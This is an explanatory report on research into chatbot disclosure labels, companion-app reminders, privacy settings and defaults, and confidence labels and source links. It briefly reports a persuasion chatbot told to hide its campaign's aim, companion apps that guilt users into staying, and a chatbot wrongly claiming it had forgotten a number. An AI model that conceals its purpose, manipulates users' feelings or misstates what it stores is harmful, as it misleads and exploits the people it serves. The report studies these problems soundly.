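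A third group saw the label and also the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and wanted stronger penalties for it.

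The experiment can't show which part of this notice mattered, and its mention of the order to conceal the aim may have been the most damaging part. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages, whereas in real life they could have closed the window. The effect might fade as people got used to such notices, and a campaign could lie about its purpose. Still, this notice gave people new information. The EU already makes political advertisers name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that those rules don't cover AI chatbots.

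### When a person admits to using AI

Discussions of this question often bring up a different kind of disclosure, in which a person says they used AI to do their work. If the woman's doctor sends her a letter about her ferritin and mentions that the doctor used ChatGPT to draft it, the woman knows she is dealing with a human. The disclosure tells her how the doctor wrote the letter, which could affect her trust in the doctor.

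Disclosing AI use reliably lowers trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he or she had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the result or that AI had only done the proofreading, did not prevent the fall. People who often used AI reacted the same way.

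Not disclosing the use of AI is also risky, because trust fell further when somebody else exposed it. More detailed disclosures may help in some settings. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* studied disclosures in news articles and found that not all of them reduced readers' trust. About two-thirds of its participants preferred a detailed disclosure.

These findings don't show what happens when a chatbot identifies itself, so the 20% fall isn't evidence against Article 50. A student who trusts a professor less may think the professor took a shortcut, and that suspicion wouldn't apply to a chatbot.

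### Do companion apps need repeated reminders?

New York requires a reminder every three hours for everyone who uses an AI companion. An early version of California's SB 243 would have done the same, according to an analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly. The final law kept the reminders only for users the company knows are minors.

Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* quotes the New York lawmaker Alex Bores on the disclaimer's purpose. He accepts that users know they are talking to an AI but thinks they come to treat it like a human anyway. He argues that a reminder interrupts the growth of emotional attachment.

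Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued against reminding users that a chatbot isn't human in a February 2026 opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Laestadius also fears that reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't a person could make them feel even more alone. The two researchers warn that, in extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

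There is good evidence that knowing a chatbot is an AI does not by itself prevent attachment, and ELIZA's users were an early sign of this. In a study cited by Harvard University, users of Replika, a popular companion app, rated their AI companion as closer to them than any human except a family member.

But Bores claims that a reminder draws users' attention to a fact they already know, as an exit sign can for a film-goer absorbed in a story. Showing that attached users know they are talking to a machine therefore doesn't refute him. The argument about confiding has a similar weakness, because if people already open up to a chatbot because it isn't human, one more reminder gives them no new reason to. The fear of distress is harder to dismiss, because it rests on the same assumption as Bores's claim, that a reminder can bring back to mind something the user had put aside. The only disagreement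 is over whether that would do the user good.

Two studies give Bores limited support. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships with other people. But users who most wanted connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with real people. Reminders might reduce these effects if they made the chatbot seem less human, but the trial did not test reminders, and larger effects are not necessarily harmful.

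*CompanionSim* (2026) asked Americans to rate chatbots that behaved in different ways. Participants found chatbots less likeable when they gave disclaimers or referred to themselves as AI, and had less "cognitive trust" in them, which roughly means confidence in their competence. The study did not report a similar fall in "affective trust", or emotional trust, which is probably closer to what Bores wants to limit. A chatbot that interrupts the conversation to say it is an AI may also irritate people in a way that a banner at the top of the screen does not, which could be why the British label had no effect on warmth.

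Three hours is also a long time between reminders. In New York, someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every evening would see seven opening notices a week but never a three-hour reminder. Someone who talked for seven hours without stopping would see three notices. California law may not require any notices for either person if they are adults who know they are using an AI.

Companies can also undermine their own notices. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative tactics when a user said goodbye, such as making her feel guilty for leaving. These tactics made people stay longer. A user could read that her companion is not human and still feel guilty about closing the app. The early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their companions from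 encouraging people to use them more, but the final law does not. The British experiment on political persuasion suggests that telling users about these tactics might help more than reminding them that they are talking to an AI.

No trial seems to have compared companion users who get regular reminders with similar users who don't. A company could run one fairly easily by switching the reminders on for a random half of its adult users outside New York and asking both halves about loneliness and attachment some months later. It would need to analyze isolated users separately, because a small benefit for most people could hide serious distress in a few. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want research on when to pause reminders as well as when to send them, since a reminder that does no harm in a chat about films could hurt in one about grief.

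### Is lower trust a cost or a correction?

Luo and colleagues lean towards counting every lost sale as a cost of disclosure to the company, because they attribute the fall in purchases to a bias against chatbots that were objectively competent. But the published results count purchases, which can't show whether buying left anyone better off. If the callers were selling financial products that some customers did not need, the notice may have saved those customers money.

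The cooperation game is better evidence that disclosure has a real cost. People who cooperated more with the bot also earned more (a correlation of 0.58), so those put off by the word "bot" probably lost money. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think the people who deal with bots should decide whether better results are worth some deception. But a bot can't ask someone for permission to pose as a human without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

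When a chatbot is used to persuade people, whether disclosure helps depends on who is using it. Halving the influence of a campaign that conceals its aim seems to be what lawmakers want. But a public health agency that used a chatbot to explain vaccination might lose as much influence if it disclosed this, even if everything the chatbot wrote was true. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr raise this problem themselves.

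The Commission's stated aim of calibrated trust requires more than lowering trust. Suppose the clinic's chatbot is right in 80 replies out of 100. Before the notice appears, patients act on 90% of its replies without checking, right and wrong alike, which means 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. Afterwards they act on 70%, or 56 right and 14 wrong. They avoid four mistakes but check 16 more replies that were right, and the replies they accept are no more reliable than before. To do better, patients would have to know which replies to doubt, and a notice that is the same for every reply can't provide that information.

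Avoiding four mistakes is probably worth 16 unnecessary checks when the question is about a blood test, since a check may take only a phone call and a missed illness can be serious. It is probably not worth that many when the question is about the clinic's opening hours.

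## Do privacy policies and settings correct mistaken beliefs?

Privacy settings have corrected few mistaken beliefs in the studies so far. Some people could not find the right setting, and others found it but misread it or doubted that it worked. Warnings shown just before a message is sent have worked better, although they changed what people typed more than what they knew. Privacy policies probably help less than either, since anyone who wants to compare the main chatbots has to read dozens of documents.

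### The switch that also turned off chat history

In August 2023, ChatGPT users could stop OpenAI from training on their chats in two ways. A switch in the settings stopped the training but also turned off chat history. A form, which OpenAI linked to from a help article, stopped the training and kept the history. Of the 19 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, 18 found the switch, but none found the form on their own.

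Five participants hesitated or refused to opt out because they wanted to keep their history. One of them was annoyed at having to provide training data in exchange for it and said it was "like something mandatory". Another would probably not have filled in the form anyway, because they assumed that a form so hard to find would also be complicated.

Zhang and colleagues call this a dark pattern, a design that steers users towards the choice that suits the company. The form let users make the two choices separately, so OpenAI probably had no technical need to join them in the settings. The design also makes opt-out figures from that time hard to interpret, because users who left training on may not have minded it, or may have minded it less than losing their old conversations.

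OpenAI later replaced the form with a privacy portal. By autumn 2024, the training opt-out had its own switch, judging by the settings page copied for an experiment in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026). The opt-out still covers only future chats.

Six of the 2023 participants thought they could opt out for a single conversation, as with a browser's private mode. Chatbots now offer a similar option for memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini and the incognito chats in Claude, which keep a conversation out of the memory feature. Users have to choose this before they start, so it can't help someone who realises halfway through that they have said too much.

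### Nine controls and a delete button

Even a setting that people can find may not reassure them. In a 2026 study, Kwesi and colleagues first identified the privacy and security controls that chatbots offer. They searched Apple's App Store in August and September 2025 and narrowed the results to 344 chatbot apps. They examined the 34 most popular, then random batches of the rest until two batches in a row contained no new kind of control. In the 87 apps they examined, they found nine kinds of control that were available for free.

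They then surveyed 354 American adults, recruited through Prolific, who used a chatbot for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each participant imagined trying a new chatbot to talk about anxiety, low mood or trouble in a relationship. The researchers described four of the nine controls, one at a time, and told participants to assume that each was available exactly as described. Participants rated how each control, compared with not having it, would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be. The seven-point scale ran from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase".

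The published results are instead odds ratios, which compare each control with a button for deleting conversations. Odds are the number of people who give a certain answer divided by the number who don't. If 78 people in 100 said that a delete button would make them more willing to use a chatbot, the odds would be 78 to 22, or about 3.5. The training opt-out had an odds ratio of 0.31 for willingness, so its odds would be 0.31 times 3.5, or about 1.1. That is 52 people in 100, well below 78 but still more than half.

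| Control | What the user can do | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete conversation | Remove chosen chats from the account | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete account and data | Remove the account and everything stored | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Anonymous chat | Keep a chat out of the account's history | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| No login required | Use the chatbot without an account | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
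| Sharing controls | Keep chats private or make them public | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Memory switch | Turn memory of past chats on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Multifactor authentication | Require a code or fingerprint as well as a password | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Training opt-out | Stop the company from training on chats | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Local-only processing | Run the AI on the user's own device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

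Figures of 0.71 and above are close enough to 1 that the difference from deletion could be due to chance. The subject of the imagined conversation made no significant difference.

Local-only processing did badly, although it is technically among the strongest protections in the list because the conversation need not leave the user's device. Multifactor authentication made people feel about as protected as a delete button did, but less willing to use the chatbot. Some thought it would get in the way when they needed help quickly, and one said that logging in takes more energy "when you're depressed".

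### Did any of these controls reduce trust?

Kwesi and colleagues write that the training opt-out produced the largest decrease in perceived protection, meaning that people rated it furthest below the delete button. It doesn't mean that people felt less safe with an opt-out than without one. The paper doesn't report the ratings, but its statistical model includes the cut-off points between one rating and the next, which are enough to roughly estimate people's answers.

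| Effect compared with not having the control | Increase | No change | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness, with a delete button | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| Willingness, with a training opt-out | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling protected, with a delete button | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Feeling protected, with a training opt-out | 35% | 40% | 25% |

The estimates are for a typical white participant thinking about anxiety. They assume that the average person scores zero on the paper's scale of comfort with confiding in chatbots. If the average is above zero, the real answers were more favourable than the estimates.

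On these estimates, the training opt-out made more people feel protected than unprotected. The same was true of every control on all three questions, so the study provides no evidence that offering a privacy control reduces trust overall. But about a quarter of people would feel less protected with a training opt-out than without one, which is odd because the setting can only reduce what the company does with their chats.

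### Bad news on a settings page

One reason is that many participants had apparently not considered that a company might train on their conversations until they read about the opt-out. They may have felt protected before because they assumed nobody used their chats, so for them, feeling less protected was a step towards a correct belief.

Some participants then overestimated the risk. One feared that their words would turn up in other people's sessions "no matter what I do". The opt-out should prevent this for future chats if the company honours it, and most private chats are unlikely to be recoverable from a model.

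Others did not understand the setting. One was unsure whether training "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot", a confusion Zhang and colleagues also found in 2023. Thirty-three people expressed confusion about local-only processing. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, and another thought it made the chatbot faster. People who did understand it often suspected, correctly in general, that a chatbot running on a phone would be less capable.

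The survey probably understates this confusion, because it excluded some of the people who understood the controls least. After reading each control's description, participants had to pick its definition from a list, and Kwesi and colleagues removed anyone who failed twice. However, participants who were new to a setting had read only a one-line description of it, so they had less chance to understand it than people who use it.

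Another 24 people understood the training opt-out and disliked what it implied about the company. One objected to handing over "valuable data for free". Better wording wouldn't change this person's mind, because they object to the practice itself.

The sharing controls had a similar effect. Thirty-five people worried that a wrong tap or a fault would make their conversations public, and one would have preferred a chatbot that couldn't share chats at all. The worry was reasonable, because chats had already appeared in the Meta AI feed and shared links had shown up in Google search results.

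Deletion may be popular partly because people misunderstand it. In the British survey by Malki and colleagues, about 43% of users expected that deleting their chats would, within days, remove what the model had learned from them. If Americans who confide in chatbots believe the same, some of them preferred deletion to a training opt-out because they thought deletion also did what the opt-out does. Kwesi and colleagues described deletion only as removing chats from the account's history and didn't ask what people thought happened to the model.

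Privacy controls can encourage people to say more. About a third of participants (116) said such controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open. One expected to feel free to "literally say whatever I want". Earlier research cited in the paper calls this the control paradox, in which people given more control over their information disclose more of it and can end up at greater risk. If someone confides more because she can delete the chat, but deletes it only after the company has trained on it, she would have been safer if she had had no delete button and been more cautious.

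### When people think nothing will work

About a third of participants (121) doubted that the controls would work as promised, though 40 of them still said the controls would help them open up. Fifty-nine participants (16.7%) went further and thought that no control could give meaningful protection. Better explanations of a setting are unlikely to change this view, known as privacy resignation, because people who hold it may understand what is promised and still not believe it.

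A person who doubts that deletion works may still delete her chats because she loses nothing by trying, while a resigned person sees no point. But resignation doesn't always make people careless. One participant protected secrets better than any setting could by typing only what he or she would be comfortable with everyone on the planet knowing.

Neither attitude is obviously an error. Users can't inspect a company's computers, and for several months in 2025 a court order stopped OpenAI from removing chats that users had deleted. Resigned people are mistaken mainly in treating all risks alike. One of them joked that deletion protects only "your AI girlfriend from your wife". But many participants were worried about people close to them, such as a "snoopy spouse" or relatives who knew the phone's password. Deleting chats works well against these people even if the company keeps a copy.

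People also disagreed about which design was safer. For 121 participants, an account made chats safer by keeping others out, and one asked how secure the chats could be if nobody had to log in. For 110, chats were safe when nothing linked them to the user, and one refused to use a chatbot with multifactor authentication because it would tie the conversations to a real identity. A login keeps out a curious flatmate, while anonymity makes it harder for a company or a court to connect a chat with a person. Calling a setting "private" therefore could not be right for both groups.

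### A warning before the message leaves

People also rarely think about settings pages while they are typing. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tried putting the choice in the chat itself. They built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and gave ten computer science students in the United States everyday tasks, such as summarising emails and finding a rule in a housing contract. The documents contained invented names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The researchers did not mention privacy. Each student did one set of tasks with the ordinary interface and, one to four days later, another set with a privacy panel.

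The panel appeared when a student pressed "send", before the message left the browser. It listed the sensitive details it had found and offered to replace them with labels such as "[SSN]", swap them for fake ones, or make them vaguer, for instance by reducing an address to its state and postal code. The student could also ignore the panel and send the message unchanged. If the woman with the blood test pasted in her whole lab report, a panel like this would catch her name, address and date of birth. It would let her ferritin result through because it didn't look for health information, and the chatbot needs that result anyway.

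Without the panel, eight of the ten students shared most of the sensitive details and showed no sign of thinking about it. One left out a few at first, and one barely used the chatbot. With the panel, eight masked at least some of the details it flagged. Four also began removing details before they pressed send.

The panel had shortcuts to ChatGPT's training and memory switches. Nobody touched the switches in the first session, when they were in their usual place behind the profile icon. In the second session, eight students looked at them and five changed at least one. Making the switches easier to find clearly helped, but what the students read when they reached them also mattered.

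One student saw the shortcut for training and said, "I would opt out of this". She then opened the setting, read the description, which matched ChatGPT's own, and left training on. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues criticise the description for stressing the benefits of sharing data without immediately mentioning the privacy risks. They don't report what changed her mind. She may have decided the benefits were worth it, as an informed person could, and she had little to lose because the documents were invented. Her case shows that an official explanation can reverse a decision to opt out, but it doesn't prove that the wording misleads people. An experiment could easily test how often such reversals happen by giving half of the users a description that also covers the risks.

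Another student made nearly the opposite mistake. He turned off both training and memory, then stopped masking details because the company had promised not to train on his data. That promise covers only training, so the company would still store the chat, and under OpenAI's rules staff could open it for other reasons, such as investigating abuse.

Two students turned off memory, and both were unsure or mistaken about the effect. One hadn't expected the chatbot to forget earlier messages in the same conversation. His mistake was partly due to the experiment's imitation ChatGPT, in which turning off memory left the model with only the latest message. In the real ChatGPT, which he used at home, the memory setting controls what carries over between conversations, so his expectation would have been right.

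The panel also seemed to make some people rely on it too much. The panel came with a warning that it might miss things, and it was designed to ignore financial and health details. Four students noticed or suspected such details, including a bank account number, but did nothing about them. Only one student searched for anything the panel had not flagged.

### What the students remembered

Users can mask a name without understanding what happens to it. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, surveyed the same ten students at least a week before and at least a week after the sessions.

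| Way of protecting information in ChatGPT | Students who named it before | Students who named it after |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out whole passages | 10 | 4 |
| Mask individual details | 3 | 10 |
| Opt out of training | 2 | 1 |
| Turn off memory | 0 | 2 |

Participants had learned to mask details, which they had practised repeatedly. They still didn't know they could opt out of having their data used for AI training, even though most had looked at the privacy switches. Their views on what counts as sensitive and why it needs protecting changed little.

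The part of the panel most likely to correct a mistaken belief was a set of questions and answers. One answer explained how today's chatbots differ from older systems that drew on a database, a point many Americans got wrong in the Searchlight survey. Only two students opened the questions. One read parts of the answers, and the other read none. The researchers suspect that students mistook the label "FAQs" for instructions on using the panel. The questions were also at the bottom and opened in a separate window. People in the middle of a task have little reason to stop and read about language models, however good the text is.

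Ten computer science students can't represent the public, who would probably know less at the start. Everyone used the panel in the second session, so some of the improvement could come from having done similar tasks before. Practice is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference between the sessions, but a group that used the ordinary interface twice would have shown how much it does explain. Two students found the repeated interruptions tedious after about an hour, and people who saw the panel every day might learn to click past it.

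Other researchers have built similar tools. Rescriber finds sensitive details in a message and offers to remove them or make them vaguer, and Casper automatically replaces them with placeholders. CLEAR, which comes closest to correcting beliefs, finds the parts of a privacy policy relevant to what the user has just typed and describes the risks of sending it. According to Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, none of the studies of these tools systematically measured whether users knew more about privacy later, though people who tried Rescriber felt they had learned something.

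### Labels, shorter policies and lists of memories

A privacy label, like the nutrition label on food, could state in a few lines whether a company trains on chats, how long it keeps them and whether staff may read them. Tests of such labels, or of shortened policies, on people who use chatbots are hard to find. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite studies of other technology in which privacy notices were more effective when people saw them while making a decision.

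A label would also need to be specific. "Trains on your chats unless you opt out" would correct the belief that companies never train on chats, but not the belief, held by 36% of Malki and colleagues' respondents, that opting out also removes what the model has already learned. Adding "from now on" might help. Kwesi and colleagues recommend naming settings by their results, so that "local-only processing" would become "Your conversations never leave your device". They haven't tested the new names, but they could do so cheaply by repeating their survey.

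Memory pages, which list what a chatbot has stored about a user, have been studied a little more. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos in which people thought worse of a chatbot with a memory they couldn't see and better of one whose memory was visible. This finding is about people's opinions of the chatbot, not whether their beliefs about it were corrected, and it applies only to people who see the list.

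Most privacy policies and settings may not correct mistaken beliefs. Xu and colleagues gave a chatbot with an ordinary memory page to 15 American adults who used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted a chatbot to forget something. The participants were asked to suppose that they had typed something they didn't want the chatbot to keep. Only three found the memory page. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, as one would ask a person, and two deleted the conversation.

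A chatbot's account of what it has stored is poor evidence of what is in the company's records. One participant told a chatbot to forget a telephone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The chatbot replied that it did not remember, although the number was still on the screen a few lines above. "I don't believe it," the participant said. The doubt was sensible, because the model had probably just received the number again along with the rest of the conversation.

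### A default that needs no understanding

Xu and colleagues compared this ordinary memory page with their own system, FENCE, which keeps sensitive subjects out of memory from the start. They based it on a survey of 146 people who described 179 occasions when they had wanted an AI to forget something. From these they drew up 15 categories, including health, money, family, emotional distress and poor self-image. FENCE blocks all 15 by default, and users can unblock any they want the chatbot to remember.

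A language model then checks each message. If the message falls into a protected category, the software keeps the whole conversation out of memory and deletes it after a day, unless the user decides to keep it. The same 15 people tried FENCE and the ordinary version in varying order. Twelve found FENCE's treatment of memory easier to understand, and one found it harder. Ten trusted FENCE more, and two trusted it less. FENCE did not clearly reduce mental effort.

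This is encouraging for defaults, but the experiment compared a default combined with an explanation to a page that few people found, so it doesn't show whether defaults work better than information. A short introduction explained FENCE, and a banner then named the category it had detected. Participants repeatedly used the category names to work out why the software had acted.

Participants also trusted FENCE slightly too much. In a test on 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, its language model missed about 18% of the cases where a category applied, and about 32% of the categories it flagged were wrong. Xu and colleagues also designed FENCE to control only memory, not training, staff access or data breaches. A user who felt "much safer", as one participant did, could therefore still have her conversation used to train a model. The student who stopped masking details after opting out of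 training had likewise treated protection against one risk as protection against others.

### Better information or safer defaults?

Telling everyone about the training opt-out could increase its use considerably. In Malki and colleagues' survey, about a quarter of the people who knew about the opt-out had used it. If everyone surveyed had known about it and used it at the same rate, about 25% would have opted out instead of 7%. That is close to the 26% who were more than a little concerned about training, though they needn't be the same people. The 25% estimate may be too high, because people who already knew about the setting probably cared more about privacy than the rest. But on these figures, the main obstacle was that people hadn't heard of the opt-out.

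Information rarely reaches everyone. Three of 15 people found a memory page when they had a reason to look for one, and two of ten opened a set of questions that was on their screen. The default setting applies to everyone who never looks at the settings. If training is on by default, the company uses the chats of people who object but don't know they can turn it off. The company gets less data if training is off by default, because people who would gladly contribute don't.

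The worse of these mistakes is the one that can't be undone. A user who wants to contribute her conversations can turn training on later and lose almost nothing, but a user who objects can't remove hers from a model that has already learned from them. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument about memory, since a user can add a missing fact later but may find an unwanted one hard to remove. The argument is weaker for memory than for training, because software can delete a stored note. Yet most companies turn training on by default.

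Companies argue that they need users' conversations to improve their models. Zhang and colleagues partly agree. They argue that models as capable as today's could not exist if everyone opted out and companies were also careful with public data. Many of their participants were happy to contribute. But until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had agreed to it, and it was a leading developer throughout that period. This is good evidence that a company can compete with training off by default, though Anthropic presumably dropped the policy because it expected the extra data to be valuable.

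Governments differ in how much they expect of users. The European Union's data protection law requires protection by default and also requires companies to explain their data practices in plain language. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework that relies on parents to protect their children by managing account controls. Kwesi and colleagues object that this assumes people understand the controls, which many of their adult participants did not.

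Unlike information, a default setting protects people only until the company changes it, as Anthropic did, and people who have never needed to understand the setting are the least likely to notice. A law requiring a particular default would solve this, but companies that set defaults voluntarily need to announce any change clearly.

Some choices are also too personal for a single default. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a setting that keeps subjects such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory by default. When ChatGPT's memory is on, it may store sensitive details automatically, and OpenAI suggests using a temporary chat to avoid this. The woman with the low ferritin result would be better off with Claude's default if she shares her account with her family. But if she is pregnant, she may want the chatbot to remember her pregnancy, because it affects what she should do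 about her iron. She can change the setting only if she knows it exists.

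## Does explaining how chatbots work help?

Explaining how chatbots work usually makes people more cautious, but it doesn't reliably make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Links to sources and reminders to check have helped a little with that. Lessons have changed how people use a chatbot two days later, but there is little evidence on how long the effect lasts.

Explaining how chatbots work could correct a common mistake, since 45% of Americans thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra argues that people who believe this are likely to trust chatbots too much, because they think they are getting verified facts. If he is right, correcting the belief should lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject right ones. A good experiment therefore has to count both the wrong answers people accept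 and the right answers they reject.

### "Can make mistakes"

The simplest explanation is a warning near the text box, visible to every user, that the chatbot can make mistakes. A woman who asks the chatbot about her blood test can learn from the warning that the reply may be wrong, but not whether it is.

A chatbot user may already know that chatbots make mistakes. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. In May 2025, 81% of them said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days.

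A reminder to verify a chatbot's advice can still change what people do. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 American adults to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was right about half the time on the logic questions. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

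On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder adopted 44% of the wrong suggestions they had at first disagreed with, compared with 56% for people who didn't see it. They also adopted slightly more of the right suggestions (71%, compared with 66%), though that difference could be due to chance. This pattern is close to what calibrated trust requires. However, the reminder produced no such clear improvement with the jars, and people who saw it rated the advice as less helpful. Bo and colleagues also suspect its effect would wear off. Their participants saw it four times, while a regular chatbot user might see it thousands of times.

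Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer can even increase trust, because some people take it as a sign of honesty. One of the 52 participants said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The idea is plausible, but the study's ratings are weak evidence for any conclusion. Participants who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.1 out of 5, nearly the same as those who saw a prominent banner (3.3), so many of them must have misunderstood the question or answered it carelessly.

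Two studies had different results on whether warning people about AI mistakes helps, though both involved classifying images rather than using a chatbot. In Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted pictures of tissue samples for an invented disease, with help from a system that made systematic mistakes. People told that 20% of its suggestions were wrong followed fewer bad suggestions than people given the equivalent information that 80% were right. But TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

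The difference may come from how well people could do the task alone. In Vicente and Matute's last experiment, people who worked alone made fewer errors than people who had the system's help, even those who had been warned. In a task like that, anything that makes people ignore the system will help them. The woman with the blood test probably knows less about ferritin than the chatbot does, so a warning that only made her ignore it could leave her worse off.

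### How sure is the chatbot?

A chatbot can also indicate how likely each answer is to be right. In principle, this is more useful than a general warning because the stated likelihood can differ from one answer to the next.

People respond strongly to an answer's wording. In tests reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), they relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". A 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and others found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), which summarises that experiment, adds that the effect depended on the phrasing.

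Phrases that express uncertainty help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. Ordinary replies give people little help in judging accuracy. Steyvers and others reported in 2025 that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated how accurate its answers were, and that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. People judged accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

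Bo and colleagues showed people those probabilities by shading words the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, this cut the share of wrong suggestions people adopted from 56% to 38%. The share of right suggestions they adopted also seemed to fall, from 66% to 52%, but that drop could have been chance. People rated the advice lower on every measure the researchers used. They also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

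One problem is that a word's probability differs from the probability that the sentence is true. The software shaded any word with a probability below about 0.61. Suppose a model is completing "A ferritin of 12 is" and gives a probability of 0.5 each to "low" and to "below", which would begin "below the normal range". Either answer would be correct, but the software would shade whichever word appeared. If another model gave "normal" a probability of 0.95, the false answer would appear without shading. The participants knew what the colours stood for but not how the software had chosen the words.

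The largest experiment on this suggests that labels make little difference. In June 2025, Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked for Meta at the time, showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about houseplant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong, and most came with a sign of high or low confidence.

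On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers labelled high-confidence 3.77 on average and answers labelled low-confidence 3.62. They also barely distinguished right answers (3.78) from wrong ones (3.63), although one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day and another gave a starting dose five times too high. Trust differed slightly between the kinds of label, but that difference disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, because nobody had to act on the answers. People might pay more attention to the labels when a wrong answer would affect them.

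The researchers had also interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29, who all wanted to know how confident the chatbot was but disagreed about what that meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. Although the label should encourage users to check answers, it would make one of them less likely to, because she assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "So I wouldn't need to do that".

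### Links to sources

Users can follow a link to check a claim. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how much that helps. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the aid of an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
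|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

Without links, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which makes this result less alarming. Explanations (the supporting details that chatbots normally give) made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

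Current chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the second and fourth rows are the most realistic comparison. In that comparison, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers by about six percentage points, but people still agreed with more than three-quarters of them.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links and didn't click. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, since careful people are probably more likely to click. Kim and colleagues used real pages that were mostly accurate and relevant, but in everyday use the page may not support the claim at all, as the woman who asked Copilot about thyme discovered.

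A few of Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves, which was another clue that people could notice without clicking on anything. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave population figures that made it nearer half. People agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. Anyone can look for contradictions without knowing how a language model works, although a false answer can be consistent.

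### Documents that few users are likely to read

AI companies publish a good deal about their models. A system card describes how a company tested a new model, what the model can do and how it sometimes misbehaves. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how each company wants its models to behave, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. These documents let researchers, journalists and regulators compare a company's promises with what its models do.

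They are much less useful to the woman with the blood test. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages, and many of their results are scores on tests she has never heard of. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, would mean to an everyday user. It suggests simpler summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. A rulebook describes how the company wants the model to behave, but the model may not always behave that way.

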